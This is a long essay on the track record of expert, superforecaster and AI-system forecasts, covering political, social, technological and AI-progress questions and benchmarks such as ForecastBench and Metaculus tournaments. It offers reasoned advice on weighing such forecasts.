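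On 217 questions about infectious diseases, experienced forecasters beat the average expert by 3%, and experts with forecasting experience did best. US intelligence agencies warned from early December 2021 that Russia might invade Ukraine, which it did in February 2022. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, didn't put the chance above 50% until mid-February. The agencies probably had information that the Metaculus users lacked. An assistant should not assume that generalists with good records will beat experts who have information the generalists don't.

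The clearest evidence that political experts can forecast well comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes collected 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 government analysts had made between 2005 and 2011, mostly for the following year or less. The analysts had attached probabilities to these forecasts in internal versions of their reports. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.074, and 94% were on the right side of 50%.

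The analysts were also underconfident, whereas Tetlock's experts were overconfident. Events the analysts put at 75% happened about 90% of the time. Mandel and Barnes applied a formula that pushed every forecast further from 50%, which cut the calibration error from 0.016 to 0.002. That alone would bring the Brier score down to about 0.06. An assistant that assumed all political experts were overconfident and pulled their forecasts towards 50% would have made these analysts' forecasts less accurate.

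We can compare the studies roughly by dividing discrimination by uncertainty, which gives the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explained.

| Forecasters | Longest horizon | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| The best of the experts in Tetlock's book | Mostly 5 years | About 20% |
| Border specialists | 25 years | 26% |
| Non-specialists on borders | 25 years | 30% |
| Non-specialists on proliferation | 25 years | 30% |
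| Proliferation specialists | 25 years | 59% |
| Canadian intelligence analysts | About 1 year | 76% |

The analysts' figure probably overstates their skill. Tetlock chose the questions for the experts in the book, but the analysts made whatever forecasts their reports called for. One forecast was that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months, and a rule of always predicting "no change" would have got that right too. Mandel and Barnes did not compare the analysts with such a rule. They also left out forecasts too vague to score, although the Brier score stayed below 0.10 when they counted these as partly right or as 50% guesses.

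Mandel and Barnes credit accountability for the good results. Tetlock's participants were anonymous, whereas an analyst has to defend each forecast to a manager, and several colleagues may have commented on it first. Accountability would explain the analysts' caution as well as their accuracy. If they are right, an assistant should prefer an institution's reviewed forecast to a quotation one of its staff gave a reporter. But nobody randomly assigned analysts to more or less accountable jobs, so the easier questions could explain part of the difference.

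### Forecasts of social change

*Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, by Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, describes two tournaments in which social scientists predicted 12 monthly measures of American society, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. Each team received just over three years of past data. In the first tournament, in 2020, 86 teams forecast the next 12 months. Six months later, 120 teams used the newer data to forecast the last six months of that period.

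The researchers compared the social scientists' forecasts with those of 802 members of the public who had seen the same data, and with three baselines: the historical average, a random walk (roughly, last month's value plus a random step) and a straight-line trend. In the first tournament, the social scientists beat the public on four of 12 measures and beat all three baselines on only one. In the second, they beat all three baselines on five. On political polarisation, the straight-line trend's errors were about half the size of the social scientists' errors.

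Social scientists rarely practise forecasting, which explains their poor results better than the pandemic does. Grossmann and colleagues point out that social scientists' training rewards explaining what has happened, and that they mostly study individuals and small groups, whose behaviour may not scale up to a whole society. The first year of the pandemic was hard to forecast, and data from its early months helped the second tournament's teams, but the public had no more warning of it, and the baselines did not account for it either.

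Accuracy differed between teams in ways that an assistant can use. Teams that used past data did better than the public, but the roughly half that relied only on theory or intuition did not. Simple models beat complicated ones. Having published on the topic helped a little, as did previous experience of forecasting tournaments, but a team's confidence in its forecast was unrelated to its accuracy. When a sociologist predicts that polarisation will fall, the assistant should ask whether the prediction was based on past data, and pay less attention to how sure the sociologist sounds.

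Even a theory that predicts well may forecast no better than extending past trends. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* tested a theory-based method on 60 survey questions from 2021. The method had an average squared error of 29.7, beating the 32.7 of the benchmark that the researchers had fixed in advance. Extending past trends also gave an error of 29.7. The theory may still be the best explanation of why opinion changes, so the assistant could use it to explain those changes while taking its forecasts from the trend.

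### Recessions

According to Tetlock and colleagues, macroeconomists warn that their own models have limited power to anticipate booms and busts. Experts in Tetlock's book likewise had trouble beating base rates on economic indicators. When estimating a country's chance of a recession a year or more ahead, the assistant should therefore start from how often that country has had recessions.

An economist who sees a 30% chance of recession may still publish a positive growth forecast, because growth is the more likely outcome. An AI assistant should therefore not assume that such a forecast rules out a recession, and should look for a forecast that gives the probability of a recession.

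Recessions are also rare, which makes them hard to learn from. Economists can check their growth forecasts against new figures every quarter, but they may see only a handful of recessions in a career, each with a different cause.

### Judging a field that nobody has scored

Most fields have no scored forecasting record, so the assistant has to judge whether their experts could have learned to forecast. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) argues that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on these conditions despite coming from opposing camps. Kahneman had spent a career studying errors of judgement, and Klein had studied the successes of firefighters and nurses.

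Nurses in a neonatal ward meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it. Experience can't make up for this because, as Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making*, it gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

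Experts can learn the wrong lesson from feedback when their own actions help cause the outcome they predicted. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing between patients, and so infected them. Similarly, a prominent prediction that a bank will fail can cause people to withdraw their money and start a bank run.

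A job title is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review that listed intelligence analysts among the professions with poor judgement, but the Canadian analysts did well. Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for a person to be expert at some tasks and not at others. Weather forecasters, for instance, are better at predicting temperature than hail.

The two conditions explain much of the record, but not the success of the proliferation specialists. Kahneman and Klein called long-term political forecasting "simply impossible", citing Tetlock's book. By then the specialists had already made their 25-year forecasts, with almost no feedback, and scoring in 2022 showed that they had done well. This was probably because they knew the few things a country needs before it can build a bomb, and relied more on reasoning from those than on intuition. An assistant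 should therefore trust an expert more when the event being forecast has a short list of known requirements, even if feedback is slow.

| What to check | More reason to rely on the expert's forecast | Less reason |
|---|---|---|
| How many similar cases has the expert seen end? | Dozens | A handful, each with a different cause |
| How soon does the expert learn the result? | Within days or months, with no room for argument | After years, or never clearly |
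| What does the outcome depend on? | A few requirements that anyone can verify | Many people reacting to one another |
| How did the expert make the forecast? | From past data, with a number and a date | From theory or a story alone |
| Who challenges it? | Managers or colleagues who will remember it | Nobody |

These are reasons to expect skill, but a scored record on similar questions should override them. The table omits confidence, fame and years of experience because the studies found them useless or misleading, except that senior Canadian analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, perhaps because their experience included regular review.

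Suppose an official asks a specialist in energy policy whether a hydrogen subsidy will survive the next election. The specialist has seen few such subsidies face a change of government, and each result took years to arrive, so an answer of "almost certainly" deserves little trust as a probability. But the assistant can verify what it would take for the subsidy to end. Repeal may need a majority in both houses of the legislature, or the subsidy may expire unless renewed. The assistant should get these conditions from the specialist, check which ones current polls suggest will be met, and start its probability from how often new governments have repealed their predecessors' energy subsidies.

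## How well experts forecast technology, including AI

The price of hydrogen in 2035 depends on how quickly the technology improves as well as on the fate of the subsidy. In a 2022 tournament, a group of experts and superforecasters predicted the cost of renewable hydrogen two years ahead and the progress of AI. They expected hydrogen to get cheaper much faster than it did and AI to improve much more slowly than it did.

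### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for this tournament, which was mainly about catastrophes such as nuclear war, pandemics and the loss of control over AI. Most of those forecasts can't be scored for decades, but some of the 172 questions were short-range, and by mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of those.

Four of the questions were about AI. Three covered how well language models would do on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems that developers use to compare models. The fourth was when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the progress that occurred.

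| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These percentages are the chances forecasters gave to a result at least as good as the real one, so calibrated forecasters would average about 50%, not 100%, over many such questions. Results would exceed their expectations about as often as they fell short. The experts' 24.6% is therefore a moderate miss and the superforecasters' 9.7% a bad one. The four results are also closer to one miss than to four, because the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all of them. The forecasters had finished by October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

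On climate technology, both groups erred the other way.

| Outcome in 2024 | Domain experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of renewable hydrogen, per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The experts' hydrogen figure was less than half the real cost, only two years out. Their carbon-capture figure was 60 times too high.

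A correction for expert bias has to come from forecasts about the same technology, or at least about one that resembles it in some way the assistant can explain. Suppose someone had learned from hydrogen that experts are too optimistic about technology, and so cut the probabilities experts gave to rapid AI progress to a third. The average would have fallen from 24.6% to 8.2%, which is less accurate than the superforecasters' figure.

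The domain experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about hydrogen. Their better result on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect a lot of progress in their own subject, which makes forecasts more accurate when the subject happens to be moving fast.

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best group of participants beat the worst by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat a forecast of "no change" or a simple extrapolation of the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak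 evidence that these medians beat "no change", but no evidence that they beat the trend extrapolation.

The baselines did well partly because of the choice of questions. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Predicting "no change" works well for the number of countries with nuclear weapons but badly for a language model's score on a mathematics test. An assistant that learned from this tournament only that simple rules beat experts would still have to work out which rule to use.

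### Solar power and the older record

Solar power is the best-known case of experts underestimating an energy technology. In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, that rate reduces costs to 20% of their original level, whereas the average projection implied 77%.

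A rule called Wright's law would have done better. It holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles:

C = C₀ (x/x₀)⁻ᵇ

Here x is cumulative production, C₀ is the cost when cumulative production was x₀, and each doubling multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared rules like this with experts' forecasts for six energy technologies. The rules' ranges contained the actual 2019 costs much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the rules' medians were closer. Both methods underestimated progress on almost every technology.

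The official could use the same rule for electrolysers, with some care. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%, halving the cost takes about 3.1 doublings, or nearly nine times today's cumulative production. Wright's law doesn't predict when that will happen. That depends on sales, and a sales forecast can be wrong even if the cost curve is right.

The main finding of *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) was that we do not know how accurate forecasts ten or more years ahead have been, because most of the old ones were too vague to score or came without probabilities. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, regardless of when that was, and experts' predictions were much like non-experts'.

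In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 questions from a set that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications, so "people underestimate AI" is too broad a rule.

### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

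By 2025, at least one group of forecasters had got much better at predicting benchmarks. The research organization Epoch AI scored 421 survey respondents' forecasts of where AI would stand at the end of that year.

| Measure | When forecasters answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
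| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close, with Cybench the clear exception. The FrontierMath median was almost exactly right, partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were too low and those made after it were slightly too high, so the errors partly cancelled in the overall median.

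Respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by half. Many reasoned that it would keep growing two- or threefold a year, and they started from a figure that was several months out of date. Even from the correct starting point of about $6.4 billion, tripling gives $19.2 billion, far short of the $30.4 billion the companies reached. Respondents generally expected AI to transform the world within 15 years, yet they underestimated its sales and overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

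Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of those ranges contained it, but on revenue only 58% did. This is respectable calibration, and much better than that of the severely overconfident experts in *Expert Political Judgment*. But there were only seven outcomes, and one surprise can make hundreds of people's forecasts wrong at once.

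This group can hardly be called experts. The organisers recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter. About a quarter had no professional or academic experience of AI, and most of the rest had five years or less. But they followed the subject closely and, for the benchmarks, had a recent series of scores to extend. An assistant can look up such a series itself, and in 2025 extending it would have brought the assistant close to the right answer on benchmarks but not on revenue.

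### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The best source on a group with stronger credentials is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which 339 experts answer monthly surveys (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions.

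The median expert expects much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. But Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. Because a forecast depends so much on which expert you ask, "experts think" is a poor way to begin a sentence about AI.

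Most of the panel's forecasts are for 2030 or later, so its record is short. The early results suggest that the median forecast is still too low on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from late 2025. The median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed.

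The test had only 15 problems, so this result is weak evidence of five years of progress in a few weeks. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, and three different problems between them. Anyone using this result to adjust the experts' forecasts should treat it as a moderate miss.

The institute found a similar pattern a few months later. In April 2026, the best model could complete software tasks that take a human expert an hour and a half, with an 80% success rate. The evaluation group METR, which devised this measure, calls it a time horizon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected the time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and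 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the rise that experts expected by December had happened in under three weeks.

### The Millennium Prize question

One of the panel's questions shows how hard it can be to judge whether experts were right. In August and September 2025, panelists estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median estimates as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

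On 20 November 2026, 14 months after the survey closed, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best known of the seven, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematics. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). OpenAI had already solved another of the seven in September, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI's proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a disputed loophole, but Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced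 a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof.

The experts gave 10% to something that happened with a year to spare, but their forecast will probably earn an excellent score. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. Somebody therefore had to publish a solution by the end of 2025 for the institute to recognise it by the end of 2027. If the question resolves as no, the experts' Brier score on that part will be 0.01, while a mathematician who had foreseen both proofs and carelessly answered 90% would score 0.81.

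In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland describes cutting the 2027 probability to 2% after reading the rules, while giving 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The panel's medians for 2030 were about half of Mayland's, at 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters. Mayland suggested that the rules might have lowered the panel's forecasts.

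We can see how much difference that could make. For the 2030 question,

P(recognised by 2030) = P(published by 2028) × P(recognised in time, given publication)

An expert who gave the Clay Institute an even chance of acting in time would have to put the chance of a published proof at 40% to reach a forecast of 20%. An even chance is not too pessimistic, since the institute took seven years to award its only prize so far. The wait for the Riemann hypothesis prize may not even have begun, because Alpöge released the Lean proof instead of a conventional paper.

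The rules excuse only some of the low forecasts. Many panelists who gave low probabilities wrote that AI of the current kind could not do the task at all. Some said that the field needed entirely new architectures. One specialist wrote that existing systems could only apply known techniques to get results that top mathematicians would find very easy. These claims about how AI works were wrong. Someone who gave 10% because of the two-year wait deserves more trust on the next mathematical question than someone who gave 10% because they thought language models cannot be creative, even though both will get the same score.

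The panelists who gave high probabilities often relied on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be 12 to 18 months from solving one of the problems. Mayland gave this statement more weight than anything else, while others dismissed it as corporate promotion. The date proved roughly right, although rivals solved the problem first. A claim from someone with a product to sell can still contain information that outsiders lack.

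If a user asks whether experts saw this coming, the assistant should say that most did not expect AI to prove such a theorem so soon, as their written reasons show. It should also explain that the 10% and 20% were forecasts of an award, because quoting them as forecasts of a proof makes the experts look worse than they were.

### Reading a forecast of AGI

Widely quoted forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive need the same care. The institute's spring 2026 survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

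Panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median was 80%. Assuming this would happen, they put the chance of AGI at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which interpolation puts around 2057 or 2058. These results are approximate, because each figure is a median over different people, but reporting that "experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050" would put the date about seven years too early.

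Even the researchers got this kind of wording wrong when the panel's white paper said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030, as a discussion under *Introducing LEAP* explains, and the institute corrected its text after readers objected. An expert who was certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would have answered 23% while seeing no chance that most of the panel would choose it.

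### Specialists or superforecasters?

People who accept all these results still disagree about whom to trust on AI. Some who work in AI safety think superforecasters' opinions on the subject deserve little weight. Superforecasters earned the title mainly on geopolitical questions, and skill at predicting elections and ceasefires may not carry over to AI. Some people who have talked to them about AI describe them as sensible but poorly informed, and say their arguments rest on how rarely new technologies have caused catastrophes. That is the wrong base rate if AI is more like a new intelligent species than a new machine.

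The 2022 benchmarks are the main evidence for this view. On the four questions, the domain experts gave what happened about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. If the questions were independent, these ratios would multiply to 65, and someone who started with a one-in-three belief that the domain experts had the better picture of AI progress would now be 97% sure of it. But if the four results all reflected a single surprise, it would be fairer to use the typical single ratio, about 2.8, which would raise that person's confidence only from 33% to 59%. The truth is somewhere in between, and I would put it nearer the low end.

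The case for superforecasters starts from the questions users ask, which are usually about whether AI will take over a job, drive their taxi or lead to a new law, and seldom about next year's MMLU score. The answers depend on regulation, business and public opinion as well as on what the models can do. Nobody has a proven record across all of these areas, and an AI researcher may know no more than anyone else about how city governments license taxis. Mayland predicted that self-driving cars would provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, compared with the expert median of 7.3%, and attributed the gap to experts thinking too little about regulators and physical obstacles. The actual share in 2027 will be a small test of the argument.

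On hydrogen and carbon capture, too, the specialists knew more than the superforecasters but forecast less accurately, apparently because they expected too much of their own field. Across all 38 questions in the 2022 tournament, neither group had a real advantage.

Superforecasters have since raised their expectations of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute twice asked panelists, about nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39, which roughly halved the gap between them. By spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected an AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100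 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and experts gave 62%. An assistant that still raised superforecasters' AI forecasts because of their 2022 errors would be making a correction that superforecasters have already made.

Specialists have the better record on what AI models will be able to do in the next year or two, and the recent trend in scores is a good check on their forecasts. For questions about adoption, law or money, there is no good reason to leave out either group, and the median forecast across both is likely to be more accurate than that of a typical member of either.

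We have no track record for judging whose forecasts of catastrophe to believe. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the specialists in the 2022 tournament were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. The institute found that the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. Similarly, Epoch AI's respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 benchmarks as those who expected it later. If a user asks how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe, the assistant can give both groups' estimates and explain why they differ, but it has no grounds for saying that more accurate forecasters tend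 to give higher or lower estimates.

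## How good the assistant's own forecasts and stated confidence are

An expert with a poor record is still worth following if the assistant has nothing better to use, and the obvious alternative is its own forecast. In mid-2025, professional forecasters clearly beat the best AI systems, but by summer 2026 their lead had almost disappeared. That result comes from questions resolved within months, and the systems that did well put far more work into each question than a chat assistant usually does.

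### How ForecastBench works

The main test of AI systems against superforecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Every question is about something that has not happened yet, so no model can have picked up the answer in training (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024). The institute releases new questions every two weeks, half of them dataset questions and half market questions.

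A program writes the dataset questions from public data series. One question from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots in a certain 30-day period than its recent average. Forecasters give a separate probability for each of up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability.

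Different forecasters answer different questions, so the institute adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty. For a market question, it measures difficulty by the market's Brier score. A forecaster who scores 0.08 where the market scored 0.10 is 0.02 better than the market, whether the question was easy or hard. The overall score gives equal weight to market questions and the other kind of question.

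In the first round, in 2024, the best language models did only about as well as the median member of the public, and superforecasters clearly beat them. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that by October 2025 the best model had an adjusted score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). They extended the trend in a straight line and expected the models to catch up in November 2026.

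In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

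"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally good". If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. A gap that chance could easily produce may still reflect a real difference in accuracy, and chance can produce larger gaps when there are fewer questions. The institute interpreted the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

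### A human score from 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days. Its response, *Not So Fast*, points out that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams, which makes them more accurate.

The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute concedes the main point, that no 2026 system answered the same questions as the superforecasters. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable every month. Superforecasters may also have improved since then. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top human forecasters already use AI for research. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have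 appeared by early December.

Comparing published scores from different dates can also mislead. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 on the leaderboard's 100-point scale, although they had made no new forecasts. The scale moves with the difficulty of the whole pool of questions, which had become harder. A model's August score was therefore not directly comparable with the superforecasters' April score.

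### What a market score measures

Forecasters on ForecastBench's main leaderboard can see the market price when they answer a market question, so they can score well by copying it. Bastani and colleagues found GPT-4.5 doing almost exactly that. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and it submitted the price unchanged on 26 of 122 questions.

In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) checked whether anyone had improved on the market price. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the price. None was reliably better after Dominus allowed for the few that would look good by luck.

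| Forecaster, on market questions | Leaderboard score | Same score as a Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.25 |
| Basic models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Basic models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

(The leaderboard score is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the adjusted Brier score.)

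The basic models had no search tools, and without the market price they did barely better than someone who always says 50%. Yet half of these questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, and anyone who followed the news would have found many of them easy. When given the price, the models did worse than if they had just repeated it. An assistant that answers from its training alone will therefore probably add very little on a matter that depends on recent events.

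Superforecasters and Cassi's system appear to have beaten the market, and each passes a test that does not correct for the other 525 on the leaderboard. Dominus considers the test fair because other people had singled out these two beforehand. That argument works well for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, though only 57 of their market questions have resolved. It is weaker for Cassi's system, because the institute singled it out for topping the same leaderboard.

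Dominus's test was also harder than it sounds, because it compared forecasters with the up-to-date price, while the price they saw was ten days old by the time their forecasts were due. But the results were similar when the forecasts were compared with the older price, as 204 of 273 leaderboard entries did no better than a copy of it.

A forecasting system can be less accurate than a prediction market and still add information to the market price. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested a system built by the investment firm Bridgewater and run by several AI agents on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. The system was slightly less accurate than the market price, but the two combined were more accurate than the price alone. Where a busy market exists, the assistant should therefore start from its price and adjust it a little. No such market exists for the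 cost of hydrogen in 2035, so the assistant would have to forecast it without the help that raised the basic models' scores from 51.5 to 68.1.

### Metaculus's tournaments

Better evidence of independent skill comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, which regularly compares AI systems ("bots") with ten professional forecasters who have excellent records. According to Metaculus, 173 bots forecast 297 questions in its spring 2026 tournament, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of these. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, which addresses Good Judgment's complaint about superforecasters working alone. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

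Metaculus then compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, which it chooses by their results on the other questions. The bots' score on each question is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. Zero means a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table converts each average score into a more familiar form.

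| Tournament | Bots' average score | Where bots gave the outcome 50%, professionals gave about |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 56% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 60% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 61% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 50.6% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 50.1% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the gap of 0.26 points, so a gap at least that large would appear 93.5% of the time between equally good teams. The p-value also implies a margin of error wide enough that a true lead of about six points for either side would fit the data. That lead would still be much smaller than the professionals' lead a year earlier.

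Professionals kept more of an advantage as individuals. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots also mattered. A team of all 274 scored −12.08. Weak forecasters drag down an average when they make up most of it.

### How far these results apply to a chat assistant

The systems near the top of these rankings search repeatedly, run several forecasts and combine them. An ordinary chat reply is usually one attempt with little or no searching. The closest comparison in the spring tournament was a set of bots that Metaculus ran itself, each with a single standard prompt. The best of them came 18th of 173, though even that bot read a news summary and averaged five forecasts. Metaculus also ran eight models both at a normal setting and at one that let them reason longer before answering, and all eight scored better with longer reasoning. GPT-5.1's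 average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3.

The gap between general models and specialised forecasting systems may not last. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind, and expects them to match top humans by the end of 2026. A developer can close much of the gap sooner by letting the assistant search and run a question several times when a user asks for an important forecast.

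A much bigger limit is that the forecasts scored so far are mostly short-term. Metaculus's questions resolve within a few months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the resolved questions on ForecastBench lean towards the shortest horizons. ForecastBench's first round was in July 2024, so its three-year forecasts can't be scored until July 2027, and its ten-year forecasts can't be scored until 2034. Nobody has a record of how well AI systems forecast 10 to 25 years ahead.

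Researchers can't easily test a current model's forecasting on old questions, because a model trained on text from 2026 has already learned what happened after 2016 and can't exclude that knowledge on request. Even over short periods, Alur and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to keep later news out of the search results when they tested their system on past events. Specialists in nuclear proliferation, by contrast, have a good 25-year record, though a small one. On a question like theirs, the assistant has no evidence that its own forecast is better.

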